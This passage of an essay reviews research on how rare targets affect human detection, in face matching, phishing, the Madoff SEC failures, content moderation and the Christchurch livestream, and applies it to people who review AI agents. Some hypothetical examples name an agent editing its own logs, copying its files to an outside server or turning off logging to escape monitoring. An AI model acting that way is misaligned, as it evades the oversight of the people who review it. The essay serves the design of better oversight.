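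Bindemann, Avetisyan and Blackwell had reached the opposite conclusion four years earlier in *Finding Needles in Haystacks* (2010). In four experiments, people detected mismatches equally well whether 2% or 50% of the face pairs were mismatched. This held when they could view all the faces repeatedly and when they had little time.

In *You shall not pass*, Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues (2020) think the design hid the effect. Everyone judged 49 pairs and then one critical mismatch. The low-prevalence group had seen no mismatches before it, and the other group had seen 24. But those 24 were easy to spot, with an average similarity rating of 0.20, while the critical pairs averaged 0.56. People who had grown used to obvious mismatches may have accepted the subtle one as a match, which would cancel any advantage from having seen mismatches often. Both photographs of a person also came from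 the same day, so people had less reason to explain a difference away. Only the last pair counted, so each person contributed one answer to the comparison.

Bindemann's team also gave participants no feedback, which may matter most. Without feedback, people can estimate the base rate only from their own answers, including the wrong ones. When Weatherford and colleagues used photographs from the same collection, people wrongly rejected 11% of matching pairs. At that rate, someone who saw 49 genuine pairs would flag about five of them and, without correction, would have no reason to think that impostors were rare.

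Later experiments mostly support this explanation. In *The persistent low-prevalence effect in unfamiliar face-matching*, Papesh, Heisick and Warner (2018) found that people responded to the rarity of mismatches only when they received feedback after each trial, and that they did so by shifting their criterion, with no change in sensitivity. In two experiments, Weatherford and colleagues compared full feedback, feedback after errors only, and no feedback, with mismatch rates of 10%, 50% and 90%. The mismatch rate changed the pattern of errors only in the groups with feedback, but there were only about nine students in each combination of feedback and mismatch rate. In the harder experiment, the criterion shifted even without feedback.

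People can also learn the rate by being told. Davis and colleagues first tested 769 people without telling them the mismatch rate. More than half were ordinary participants, and the rest were "super-recognizers", who are exceptionally good at recognizing faces. The ordinary participants were, if anything, more accurate when mismatches or matches were rare. In a second experiment, 841 people were told the true rate in advance, and the low-prevalence effect appeared. Both results fit the larger criterion shift that Caruso and colleagues found in experiments with constant feedback.

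The studies don't fully agree. The thesis *An analysis of face matching accuracy and related variables* pooled earlier experiments and found no significant effect of the mismatch rate. Its follow-up experiment found that awareness of the rate made the low-prevalence effect smaller. Perhaps some people relax when they hear that impostors are rare, while others take it as a warning. The wording of the instructions could determine which reaction people have.

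An experiment with AI advice also gave mixed results. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) gave 78 people advice from a face-recognition program that was right about 93% of the time, without telling them the mismatch rate or whether their answers were correct. When mismatches fell from 50% to 10% or 5%, accuracy did not change reliably, but people leaned further toward answering "match". Bad advice could have caused this shift even if rarity had no effect. Each person saw only two mismatches in the 5% block, and the program wrongly called one of them a match, whereas in the 50% block it was wrong about two mismatches out of 20.

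Real screeners get feedback that is scarce and lopsided. Weatherford and colleagues point out that a screener who rejects a genuine ID soon finds out, because its owner produces another document. If she accepts a fake, she will probably never hear of it. Nearly all the mistakes she learns about are therefore false alarms, which would raise her criterion for rejecting an ID even if fakes were common. A programmer who supervises a coding agent is in much the same position. If she blocks a harmless command, she sees the work stop, but the damage from a command she should have blocked may appear weeks later or never.

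### Security staff did no better

In *Passport officers' errors in face matching*, White, Kemp and Jenkins (2014) asked passport officers to compare photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the "fraudulent" photographs, and in a second test they were no more accurate than students, despite their experience.

Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, tested whether experience helps people catch fakes when fakes are rare. Their largest experiment had 1,462 participants, more than 500 of them professionals such as police officers, security guards, bouncers and bartenders. Each person compared 100 short videos of faces with passport photographs, and 10%, 50% or 90% of the passports belonged to someone else.

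The professionals missed rare fakes about as often as everyone else. Neither their years of experience nor their days of training predicted how many they caught. Several kinds of feedback didn't help, including one that showed people their mistakes and asked them to study the differences between the faces. When fakes were rare, feedback made people more willing to accept them.

Only the use of digital aids at work, such as document scanners, predicted misses. Professionals who used them accepted about 12 percentage points more of the fakes. Weatherford and colleagues suggest that a tool that confirms the document is real may draw attention away from the face. But just 62 of the 403 professionals in this analysis used such aids, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

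These results also count against the idea that long experience with mostly harmless cases permanently makes AI overseers miss more misbehavior. If years of checking mostly genuine IDs had permanently made the professionals less willing to call an ID fake, they should have missed more fakes than novices did even when half the passports were fake, but they didn't. Bouncers and bartenders, who probably see more fake IDs than border officers do, had no clear advantage either. The share of fakes in the current session seems to matter more than the share over a career. However, the professionals may have treated the online experiment as separate from their jobs, and the survey panel that recruited them relied on their own accounts of their work.

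A short run of frequent fakes doesn't change people's judgments for long. Papesh and colleagues inserted blocks with many mismatches partway through a session in which mismatches were otherwise rare. Only one version, with 18 pairs, made people more willing to report a mismatch afterwards. The change was slight and had vanished by the last quarter of the session. The airport screeners in Wolfe's experiment kept their more lenient criterion for longer, perhaps because it is easier to learn to spot weapons in bags than to tell two strangers' faces apart.

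Sensitivity also fell in many of these face-matching experiments, whereas the pooled results from visual search showed no reliable change. Part of this drop may come from how the sensitivity measure, d', is calculated. A hit rate of 100% gives an infinite d', so researchers replace that rate with a slightly lower one, and this correction is cruder when there are fewer cases. Under Weatherford and colleagues' formula, a person who made no mistakes would score about 3.5 when 50 of 100 passports were fake, but only about 2.9 when 10 were. The correction can't explain the whole drop, because their earlier experiments also found one with a measure based on the full range of confidence ratings. When faces are hard to compare, rarity may change what people look for as well as how much evidence they demand.

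### Phishing emails and better filters

Email is a useful test because most people already review it every day. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) had a small sample of students each handle 300 emails in a simulated office job involving sensitive personal information. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails (3, 15 or 60 per student). Attacks succeeded significantly more often at the 1% rate. As attacks became rarer, accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of the attack rate, as detection did in the phone game with rare forbidden items.

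Sawyer and Hancock conclude that when an automatic filter stops more attacks, users see attacks less often and become more likely to fall for the ones that get through. They call this the prevalence paradox. An attacker could exploit it by keeping attacks rare.

The paradox reduces a filter's benefit but will seldom cancel it. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 emails are attacks and the user misses 20% of them, so 10 succeed. A filter that stops 80% of attacks leaves 10 among 960 emails, or about 1%. If the user's miss rate then doubles to 40%, four attacks succeed. That is two more than at her old miss rate, but still fewer than the 10 that succeed without the filter. The filter can't do net harm in this example, because her miss rate would have to grow more than fivefold, to over 100%.

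Filters block the obvious attacks and let the well-disguised ones through, so the user's d' falls along with the base rate. An organization that compares its staff's detection rates before and after it installs a better filter can't tell how much of any decline comes from the lower base rate and how much from the lower d'.

AI monitors that send flagged transcripts to reviewers increase the share of failures those reviewers see. But if a monitor blocks failures automatically, a person who checks the remaining output sees fewer of them, like an email user whose filter has already removed most fraudulent messages. An AI company may use both arrangements at once, and the two groups of reviewers will then experience very different base rates.

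The evidence that rarity itself harms phishing detection is not solid. The 1% group in Sawyer and Hancock's experiment faced only three attacks per person, and a later replication attempt with real emails found no significant change in misses, criterion or sensitivity. *So Many Phish, So Little Time* (Sarno and Neider, 2021) did find a different kind of effect, in which low phishing prevalence reduced people's sensitivity, a change that a criterion shift alone can't explain.

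One explanation is that people who rarely see phishing emails stop checking the details that give a fake away, such as the sender's address. They would then have less evidence to weigh, and telling them to be more suspicious would not restore it. But detection was close to chance in all of Sarno and Neider's experiments, and participants were overconfident, so the result may not apply to people who know what to look for.

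Bank fraud analysts would be a closer comparison for people who review AI alerts, since both work through a queue that software has selected. No controlled experiment seems to have tested how fraud analysts judge the same transactions at different fraud rates. The nearest evidence is from computer security, where Sawyer's *Cyber Vigilance* reports that people monitoring a simulated cyber-defense display did worse when threats were rarer and when events came faster, and that they found the work mentally demanding. But watching a display is more like the old vigilance experiments than like investigating an alert, where an analyst can open the account history and call the customer.

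### The Madoff examinations

In all of these experiments, the participants knew what kind of fraud to look for. But examiners at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, looked for the wrong kind when they examined the investment manager Bernard Madoff. Until he confessed in December 2008, Madoff ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, in which an operator pays earlier investors with money from later ones. *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009), by the SEC's Inspector General, H. David Kotz, describes what went wrong.

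Kotz counted six substantive complaints to the SEC between 1992 and 2008 that should have led its staff to ask whether Madoff was trading at all. In 2003 a hedge fund manager questioned whether Madoff could be trading options in the volumes he claimed, and noted that nobody else could reproduce his returns. In 2005 Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst, sent the SEC a document with about 30 warning signs. He offered two explanations, calling a Ponzi scheme "highly likely" and front-running unlikely.

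Front-running means trading ahead of a customer. A broker who knows a large order is coming buys the shares first, then profits when the order pushes up the price. Madoff also owned a large, genuine business that handled other firms' orders. This gave him the information needed for front-running, which could have explained his unusually steady profits. Two SEC teams examined his firm in 2004 and 2005, and both concentrated on front-running. A supervisor told Kotz that front-running was his team's area of expertise.

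This was misfiling, even though front-running is also a crime. The choice mattered because Madoff was inventing his firm's records. Front-running involves real trades, so an examiner who suspects it studies the timing of trades in those records and has no particular reason to ask an outsider whether the trades took place.

Base rates may have encouraged this mistake. The SEC had seen Ponzi schemes before, but one worth billions of dollars, run by a former chairman of the Nasdaq stock market, was far outside its usual experience. An examiner could reasonably have started out strongly favoring front-running as the explanation, but not have kept favoring it whatever the evidence showed.

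The SEC did receive evidence against Madoff's claims about his trading. During the second examination, a supervisor contacted a financial institution through which Madoff claimed to clear his trades. It replied that he had no activity there in the period in question. The supervisor did not follow this up, and his examiners told Kotz that they never saw the reply. In the investigation that followed Markopolos's 2005 complaint, enforcement staff asked the securities industry's own regulator whether Madoff had held options on a particular date. It answered that he had not, and they took no further steps.

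Suppose an examiner had thought front-running 99 times as likely as a Ponzi scheme, and a report of missing trades 20 times as likely under a Ponzi scheme as under front-running. One report would have raised the chance of a Ponzi scheme from 1% to about 17%, and two independent reports would have raised it to about 80%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that an examiner could sensibly have kept a strong expectation of front-running after seeing one report but not after seeing both, and the two reports went to different people.

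Kotz's findings point to several other causes. The 2004 team were mostly lawyers with little experience of stock and options trading. The enforcement staff were also relatively inexperienced, and focused mostly on whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser. The two examinations were open at the same time in different offices, and neither team knew about the other until Madoff told one of them. The first team drafted a letter asking for independent trading data but never sent it, because the data would have taken too long to review.

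Deference played a part as well. Madoff mentioned senior SEC officials by name in front of examiners, and when his answers contradicted each other, the enforcement staff accepted his explanations. The earliest case is especially telling. In 1992 SEC staff suspected that Avellino & Bienes, an accounting firm, was running a Ponzi scheme, and then learned that it had placed all its clients' money with Madoff. They looked only briefly at Madoff's firm and did not trace where the money to repay the investors came from. They had the right category in mind but did not apply it to him. (Kotz found no evidence that improper ties between SEC staff and Madoff had influenced their work.)

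No one can cleanly separate these causes in a single case, especially in hindsight. Inexperience and poor follow-up probably mattered more than base-rate expectations, because one independent check would have exposed the fraud whichever explanation the examiners preferred. Expectations matter mainly because they affect which checks seem worth making. In 2006 Madoff gave the enforcement staff his account number at the clearing house that would have held his clients' shares. He later told Kotz that he had expected this to end the scheme, but the staff never asked the clearing house what the account contained.

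## Content moderation and flagging more as violations become rare

If content moderators react to rarity as baggage screeners do, they will miss a larger share of rule violations as violations become rarer. But experiments have also found the opposite reaction, in which people who see fewer clear examples of something start to count milder cases too.

### Dots, faces and research proposals

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports seven experiments with Harvard students. In the first, 21 students judged whether each of 1,000 dots was blue. The colors ranged in small steps from very purple to very blue, and each dot appeared for half a second. For one group, half the dots came from the blue half of the range throughout. For the other group, that share was 50% for the first 200 dots, then fell in steps to 6% by dot 351 and stayed there.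 The students received no feedback on their answers.

The first group judged the last 200 dots the same way as the first 200. The second group called more dots blue at the end, including purplish ones they had rejected at the start, an effect known as prevalence-induced concept change.

Levari and colleagues then tried to prevent this widening by warning people that blue dots would become less common. They asked people to give the same color the same answer every time, and offered some of them a $10 bonus if they were among the five most consistent. They also cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 6% in a single step. The category of blue still widened every time. The estimated change was about 30% smaller with the bonus than with no instruction, so the bonus may have helped somewhat. But the change was about 27% larger with the instruction alone, so asking reviewers to be consistent is not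 enough. When blue dots became more common, the category shrank.

The same thing happened with more complicated judgments. In one experiment, 48 students judged whether computer-generated faces looked threatening. When the share of threatening faces fell from 50% to 6%, the students began to see a threat in milder faces that they had earlier judged non-threatening.

In the last experiment, 84 students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short proposals for research on people. The share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, and the students then rejected more of the ambiguous ones. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that would make them itch but describe it as a remedy for itching. This experiment is the most like moderation because the students read text for as long as they wanted and applied a loosely defined standard.

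These people may not have made mistakes. There is no correct point at which purple becomes blue, so Levari and colleagues could not calculate d' or a criterion in the usual way. They could show only that people judged the same item differently at different times, which can be reasonable. As they point out, a shopper should accept speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones are scarce, but a radiologist should not start finding tumors in healthy tissue because tumors are scarce. A moderator is more like the radiologist, because a platform that allowed a post in January should still allow it in June if its rules haven't changed.

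Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, note that the effect appears in judgments of women's body size but not men's, which is hard to explain if it is an automatic response to any change in frequency. They also describe a 2022 study in which David Levari reduced or removed the effect by adding more extreme examples of the category as it became rarer. This fits a theory that people judge each item partly by where it falls in the range of items they have recently seen. If the theory is right, moderators who still see an occasional severe threat may be less likely to start treating rude remarks as abuse.

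### Why feedback changes the direction

In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (2021), Lyu, Levari and colleagues proposed an explanation for why rarity makes people stricter in some experiments and more lenient in others. People can usually tell roughly how often they answer "yes", but they can't count their mistakes unless someone points them out.

A moderator with a d' of 2 and a criterion at the midpoint judges 200 posts. If half of them are violations, she flags about 100 posts, misses 16 violations and makes 16 false alarms. If only 10% are violations, she flags about 45 posts, misses about 3 violations and makes about 29 false alarms. Without feedback, she notices only that she flags far fewer posts than before. She may conclude that she has become too reluctant and start flagging doubtful posts. With feedback, she finds that nine out of ten of her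 mistakes are false alarms, so she flags less.

To test this, Lyu and colleagues had people judge dots both with and without feedback. In each condition, the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% partway through, without warning. The 51 people in the analysis called fewer dots blue after the drop when they had feedback and more when they didn't. Their sensitivity (d') hardly changed.

People without feedback mainly called more of the doubtful dots blue, while people with feedback called fewer of them blue and also rejected some of the bluest dots. The second shift is probably worse for AI oversight, since reviewers would pass some failures that anyone would recognize.

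In a second experiment, 48 people sorted rounded and bumpy shapes, and the results were similar except when people had feedback first. Those who did kept their strict criterion after the feedback stopped, and their category did not widen. Moderators and raters who practice on items with known answers before they start work may also keep a strict criterion.

### Skin lesions, blood cells and road hazards

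Widening has been harder to reproduce in more realistic tasks. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, Wolfe (2022) collected more than 300,000 judgments from 803 people through an app in which users compete to label medical images. They judged whether each photograph showed melanoma (a skin cancer) or a harmless mole. The photographs came in blocks of 80, and either 50% or 20% of those in a block showed melanoma. People received feedback in only some blocks.

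Three other studies made similar comparisons. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, asked novices and laboratory professionals to pick out abnormal white blood cells that can indicate leukemia. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, analyzed how drivers judged road videos lasting a third of a second. (This Wolfe is Benjamin, not Jeremy, who ran the skin-lesion study.) Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, had people search for a letter T among Ls.

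| Task | Base rates compared | With feedback, when targets were rarer | Without feedback, when targets were rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 50% and 20% | Stricter criterion | No reliable change (0.34 to 0.31) |
| Blood cells, novices | 50% and 20% | Stricter criterion | No reliable change (0.04 to −0.09) |
| Blood cells, professionals | 50% and 20% | Stricter criterion | No reliable change (0.37 to 0.31) |
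| Road hazards | 50% and 4% | Danger threshold rose by 0.30 | Danger threshold rose by 0.13 |
| Letter search | 80% and 20% | More misses | No reliable change in misses, more false alarms |

The blood-cell figures without feedback come from people who had not yet done the part with feedback. The danger threshold is the rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, at which drivers were equally likely to call a video hazardous or safe.

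Removing feedback ended the strict shift for skin lesions and blood cells but did not reliably reverse it. In the letter search, removing feedback produced some widening. In the road videos, the strict shift was smaller without feedback but still statistically significant overall, although Caruso and colleagues describe that study as finding a low-prevalence effect only with feedback. The shift without feedback was no longer significant when Song and Wolfe divided the hazards into four groups by danger, which left fewer judgments in each group.

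The difference may come from how clear the right answer is. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe note that widening is most consistent for categories without a clear standard, such as "blue" or "unethical". A cell is either abnormal or not, even if it is hard to tell by looking. Moderators make both kinds of judgment. They check whether a video is a copy of a banned one, which has a definite answer, and they decide whether a joke counts as harassment, which often doesn't. Widening is therefore more likely for harassment.

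The blood-cell study also offers weak evidence that people bring a criterion with them from work. The nine professionals who started without feedback already leaned toward "normal" (0.37) when half the cells were abnormal, while the novices who started without feedback didn't lean either way. If abnormal cells are rare in the professionals' laboratories, their strict criterion may come from experience. But the base rate they were used to is unknown, and nine people is a very small group.

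There is better evidence that feedback has lasting effects. In the skin-lesion study, people were stricter after a block with feedback and few melanomas, and more lenient after a block with feedback and many melanomas. These effects occurred even when the next block had no feedback. They lasted into the second half of that block and were also present when more than two hours had passed between the blocks. Blocks without feedback had no clear effect on the next one.

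These effects lasted longer than those in the face-matching experiments, where a run of frequent fakes had little influence by the end of the session. The difference may come from the task, or the skin-lesion study may have detected smaller shifts because its sample was much larger. Either way, the mix of examples in a rater's training could affect her judgments after training ends.

### What moderators and AI raters learn about their own accuracy

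Most moderators and AI raters seldom find out whether a judgment was right, so the simplest prediction is that rarity alone won't make them more reluctant to flag content, and that they may start to flag milder cases if the standard is vague. An AI rater who reads mostly polite answers might mark a slightly blunt one as harmful. AI testers often work with fixed harm categories, which may help if the definitions are precise. Judging by the dot experiments, a general request to apply the categories consistently probably won't help.

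But people who already know that violations are rare can become less willing to flag them even without feedback, as radiologists seem to. A rater who has heard that a model almost never produces dangerous instructions may flag fewer borderline cases of those but more borderline cases of rudeness, because she has no comparable idea of how common rudeness should be.

The little feedback moderators get is also one-sided, as it is for people who check identity cards. Moderators may hear from someone whose post they wrongly removed, but they seldom hear about a violation they left up. This should push them toward leaving posts up.

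A wider category would catch some additional failures and produce more false alarms, but the failures it caught would mainly resemble the known ones. In the dot experiments, every item lay on a single scale from purple to blue, so a doubtful dot was a less blue version of a clear one. But a new kind of AI failure may not be a milder version of anything on the reviewer's list. For example, a reviewer who has started to flag blunt answers isn't necessarily better at noticing that an agent has edited its own logs.

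None of these experiments tested working moderators or varied the share of rule-breaking posts, so their application to moderation is an inference.

### True and false headlines

News headlines are closer to what moderators read. In *Adaptive Intuitions in Complex Media Environments Shape Belief in Misinformation*, Orchinik (2024) randomly assigned people to a news feed of mostly true or mostly false headlines and asked them to tell the true ones from the false. People made more errors on the rarer kind and fewer on the common kind. When most headlines were true, for example, they were more likely to mistake a false one for true.

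Errors on the rarer kind of headline were also faster. In Orchinik's computational model, these errors come from intuition, an initial leaning toward the answer that has usually been right. A quick answer leaves less time for the headline's content to correct that leaning. *Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation* reports the same pattern in a preregistered experiment and in a replication with incentives.

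This is the low-prevalence effect in text, the opposite of what happened with the research proposals. A likely reason is that people can recognize many headlines as true or false without help. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe note that people who are sure of their judgments don't need feedback to estimate how common something is. They can count the clear cases and use that estimate to judge the doubtful ones. The students on the ethics board may have been less sure of their standard, so when they rejected fewer proposals, they could have doubted the standard instead of concluding that the proposals had improved.

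Orchinik argues that people's bias toward judging news true is a rational adaptation, because most of the news that Americans read is true. But it is rational only if the goal is accuracy. A moderator with a similar bias toward judging posts harmless might be right more often, but she would also let through more ambiguous threats of violence.

The leaning persisted when people moved to a new set of headlines, and it might also persist when an AI reviewer moves between ordinary transcripts and a filtered queue. However, a moderator, unlike someone judging headlines in a survey, knows that her decision may remove someone's post or leave a threat online. That could make her slower and more careful, so the effect may differ in size in moderation even if its direction is the same.

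### The Christchurch livestream

On March 15, 2019, a gunman attacked mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. The company gave its account a few days later in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019). That account points to a problem other than moderators misclassifying an unprecedented event, which is how the case first appears.

The broadcast lasted 17 minutes and had fewer than 200 views while it was live. According to Rosen, then a vice president at Facebook, no user reported it during that time. The first report came 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. Facebook removed the video within minutes of a request from the New Zealand police, by which time it had about 4,000 views.

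Facebook reviewed reports about videos that were still live faster, because there was a better chance of getting help to someone in danger. In 2018 it extended the faster review to videos that had ended within the past few hours, but only when users reported them for suicide. The first report on the Christchurch video and a number of later ones gave other reasons, so they went through different procedures. Rosen doesn't specify which reason the first user chose or how long that report waited, so it isn't clear how much the choice of category delayed the review.

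The user was right to choose a reason other than suicide, since the video showed a man killing other people. The fault lay in the reporting system, which gave faster review only to reports of suicide once a broadcast had ended. A more alert moderator could not have fixed this if the report had not yet reached her. Rosen attributes the rule to the company's focus on suicide prevention, and Facebook afterwards began to consider adding more categories to the faster review.

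The past experience of the people who designed the rule may still have played a part. If they had dealt mostly with suicides on live video, it was natural for them to build the system around those cases. A designer can write a form that builds in the same expectations a reviewer might have, and those expectations then affect every case.

The form can't explain the first 29 minutes, because Facebook says it had no reports to review then. The lack of reports doesn't show that viewers failed to recognize the attack. A link to the stream had appeared on 8chan, a message board popular with the far right, so some viewers may have approved of it.

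The account is also disputed. Business Insider reports that Jared Holt, a journalist at Right Wing Watch, said he had reported the stream during the attack. If he did, the rule about suicide reports doesn't explain the delay, because Facebook prioritized all reports on live videos. His report must have got lost, waited too long or reached a reviewer who did not act on it, and only the last would be an error of judgment.

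Facebook's automatic detection also failed to flag the video. Rosen explains that such systems learn from thousands of examples, and few existed of this kind of attack. A more sensitive detector would also have flagged harmless, similar-looking videos, such as livestreams of video games. Facebook carried millions of live broadcasts a day, so a detector that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would have sent reviewers thousands of harmless videos daily. Rosen worried that reviewers could then miss the real emergencies. They would also have learned that a flagged shooting is nearly always a game, which would have made them more likely to misfile a real one.

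An AI company's reporting system could have the same weakness as Facebook's. Suppose it sends reports of "dangerous content" to a person within an hour but leaves all others until the end of the week. A contractor who sees an agent copy its own files to an outside server might reasonably choose "technical problem", and nobody would read her report for days. The company could tell whether the form or a reviewer was at fault only if it recorded the contractor's own description of what she saw, the category she chose, when a reviewer opened the report and what the reviewer decided.

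## How people classify something they have not met before

Facebook's reporting system had a fast route for reports of suicide but none for reports of an attack whose broadcast had already ended. Similarly, a reviewer may notice a case that fits none of the categories she knows and still not know how to classify it.

The first case of a new kind of AI failure is both rare and unfamiliar. Most of the experiments described so far can't show how people classify such a case, because participants only had to spot things they could already name. To study misclassification, researchers have to offer people several categories and then show them cases unlike any they have seen.

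### A common disease and a rare one

*Mirroring the Inverse Base-Rate Effect* (Juslin, Wennerholm and Winman, 1999) describes a 1988 experiment by the psychologists Medin and Edelson. Participants played doctors learning to diagnose six invented diseases, and they found out the correct diagnosis after each patient. The diseases came in pairs, with one disease in each pair three times as common as the other. The two diseases in a pair shared one symptom, and each also had a symptom of its own.

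John Kruschke repeated the experiment in 1996 with two pairs of diseases, and Frey and Fisher give his results in *Naive Bayesian Accounts of Base Rate Effects in Human Categorization*. In one pair, 45 patients with an earache and a skin rash had the common disease, and 15 with an earache and back pain had the rare one. After seeing 120 patients in all, participants diagnosed people with single symptoms or new combinations of symptoms.

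| Patient's symptoms | Chose the common disease | Chose the rare disease |
|---|---|---|
| Earache | 75% | 17% |
| Skin rash | 93% | 3% |
| Back pain | 4% | 91% |
| Earache, skin rash and back pain | 58% | 40% |
| Skin rash and back pain | 35% | 61% |

(The remaining answers named a disease from the other pair.)

The answers for earache make sense, because three quarters of the patients with an earache had the common disease. The answers in the bottom row are surprising, because most people chose the rare disease for a patient with both a rash and back pain. During training, a rash had always meant the common disease and back pain had always meant the rare one, so the two symptoms seem to cancel out, leaving only the base rate, which favors the common disease by three to one. Psychologists call this preference for the rare disease the inverse base-rate effect. *Model-based fMRI reveals dissimilarity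 processes underlying base rate neglect* gives a real-world example, in which a patient with a cough and unexplained bleeding may seem more likely to have Ebola than influenza.

### Why people choose the rare disease

Kruschke's explanation is that people learn the common disease first, and that this affects how they learn the rare one. Early on, they link both earache and rash to the common disease. When a patient then arrives with an earache and back pain, the earache leads them to diagnose the common disease, and they learn that they are wrong. To avoid repeating the mistake, they pay less attention to the earache and more to the back pain. They end up knowing the common disease by earache and rash, and the rare one by back pain alone. A patient with a rash and back pain therefore has all of what they remember about the rare disease but only half of what they remember about the common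 one.

The effect disappears when the two diseases share no symptom. This account predicts that result, because learners then don't misdiagnose the rare disease and so don't shift their attention. Eye tracking also fits the account, since learners look longer at the rare disease's distinctive symptom than at its shared one when the two appear together, but don't do this with the common disease. In 2005 Bohil, Markman and Maddox got a similar result with equally common diseases by making one distinctive symptom serious, such as paralysis, and the other mild, such as a stuffy nose. People favored the disease with the serious symptom, so a symptom can attract attention because it is alarming, even if the disease is not rare.

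Juslin and colleagues propose a different explanation, that people choose by elimination. Suppose someone learns that a friend's pet is either a goldfish or a Psittaciformes, and that it can fly. She may never have heard of Psittaciformes (parrots), but she can rule out the goldfish because she knows that goldfish don't fly. Similarly, people may know the common disease well enough to see that a patient with a rash and back pain doesn't fit it, and so choose the disease they know less well.

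To compare the two explanations, Juslin and colleagues added a symptom that participants had never seen. Under Kruschke's account, nothing has drawn attention to this symptom, so people should fall back on the base rate and choose a common disease, whereas under elimination they should choose a rare one. In the two groups trained with a three-to-one base rate, people chose common diseases for the new symptom 45% and 40% of the time. Neither figure was reliably below half, but the preference for rare diseases was reliable when data from a third group were added.

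That is modest support for elimination, and a later experiment found the opposite preference. Elimination also wrongly predicts that the effect will occur when the diseases share no symptom. It may still describe how some people reason, but when researchers gave 30 participants a questionnaire after a similar task, only one clearly described it. Of the 19 who had consistently favored the rare disease, 15 said they had chosen the common one. The questionnaire had just reminded them of the base rates, which may have changed what they thought they had done. An AI company that asks its reviewers how they classify odd cases could get equally unreliable answers.

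Frey and Fisher show that choosing the rare disease may not even be a mistake. A patient with a rash and back pain is odd for either disease, because one expected symptom is missing and one unexpected symptom is present. But the participants had seen 45 patients with the common disease, all alike, and only 15 with the rare one. Frey and Fisher give something that has never happened in n patients a probability of 1/(n + 1). Each disease's weight is then its number of patients multiplied by the probability of both oddities:

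common disease: 45 × 1/46 × 1/46 ≈ 0.021

rare disease: 15 × 1/16 × 1/16 ≈ 0.059

The rare disease gets 0.059/(0.021 + 0.059), or about 73%. The base rate still favors the common disease, but the long record of identical cases counts against it more heavily. This simple calculation fails for a patient with only an earache. It gives the common disease a 51% chance, but people chose it 75% of the time. Frey and Fisher needed an extra weighting for shared symptoms to fit both results.

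If this account is even partly right, long experience of normal behavior could help a reviewer notice something new, but only where normal cases look much alike. Transcripts of AI agents vary a great deal, so an unusual step in one is much weaker evidence than back pain was in this experiment.

### What the effect depends on

People don't always put an ambiguous case in the common category. But participants had learned the rare disease before they chose it, and they recognized it from back pain alone 91% of the time. They also had to pick from a short list that included it, so they couldn't have chosen a disease that wasn't listed.

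The rare disease still accounted for a quarter of the patients in its pair, and even the most extreme versions of the experiment have used one in eight. Nobody knows whether the effect holds at one in a thousand, where people might forget the rare category or never learn it. The symptoms were also easy to see and, during training, always correct. Kalish did not find the effect in a 2001 experiment where the signs of the two categories overlapped.

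Telling people the base rates can also remove their preference for the rare disease. In 2007 Johansen, Fouquet and Shanks gave people a written list of individual cases, and these people still favored the rare disease. When people also got a summary of how common each disease was, the preference disappeared. A company that tells its reviewers how rarely its model misbehaves might therefore make them more likely to dismiss a mixed case as normal behavior.

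Suppose a reviewer has learned that agents often open a settings file and then run tests, and that an agent trying to escape monitoring opens the same file and then turns off logging. If a transcript shows only that an agent opened the file, she will probably call it routine, and she will usually be right. If another agent runs tests and turns off logging, the experiments suggest that she may well suspect an escape attempt despite the tests. She could not make that connection if she had not learned what turning off logging can mean.

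### A gorilla in the lung scans

A reviewer can also miss something large and strange because she is looking for something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In the best-known demonstration, people watched a video and counted passes between basketball players in white shirts, and about half did not notice a person in a gorilla suit walk through the scene.

In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe tested whether experts do the same. They asked 24 radiologists to look for lung nodules (small growths) in five sets of CT scans. In the last set they inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and 20 of the 24 did not report it. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, the gorilla faded in and out over five images, and those 20 spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images that contained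 it. Eye tracking showed that 12 of the 20 had looked directly at it.

Those 12 radiologists looked in the right place but still missed the gorilla. Wolfe points out that they were searching for small, round, white nodules, and the gorilla was big, irregular and black. Similarly, in laboratory studies, people who follow black shapes on a screen and ignore white ones are more likely to notice an unexpected dark gray shape than a light gray one. A reviewer looking for rude or dangerous text may overlook an odd sequence of commands in the same way.

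It is less clear what the radiologists experienced. Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024) note in *Inattentional blindness in medicine* that Drew's team asked increasingly specific questions about what people had seen but did not say which answers counted as noticing. A radiologist who saw a dark patch and misclassified it as a flaw in the image might have been counted as having seen nothing.

The study also can't show that rarity caused the misses. Nodules were plentiful, at about ten per set of scans, and the researchers did not compare different rates of gorillas. They could hardly have done so, because anyone who notices one gorilla will look for more. The usual test for base-rate bias, which presents the same items at two base rates, therefore works only for failures that people already expect.

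Expertise did not clearly help people notice the gorilla. All 25 people without medical training missed it, but so few radiologists saw it that the difference means little. In a much larger survey by de Cassai and colleagues, only 34 of 699 anesthesiologists and residents reported a gorilla's head in a chest X-ray, and experience had little effect. The survey probably undercounted the people who noticed it, since it relied on them to mention the gorilla when asked for comments. Experience may help more when the unexpected object matters to the job. In a simulated traffic stop, about 58% of police trainees missed a gun in plain view on the dashboard, compared with a third of experienced officers.

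Companies probably can't solve this by hiring more attentive reviewers. Hults and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 74 samples in which standard tests of cognitive ability hardly predicted who would notice an unexpected object.

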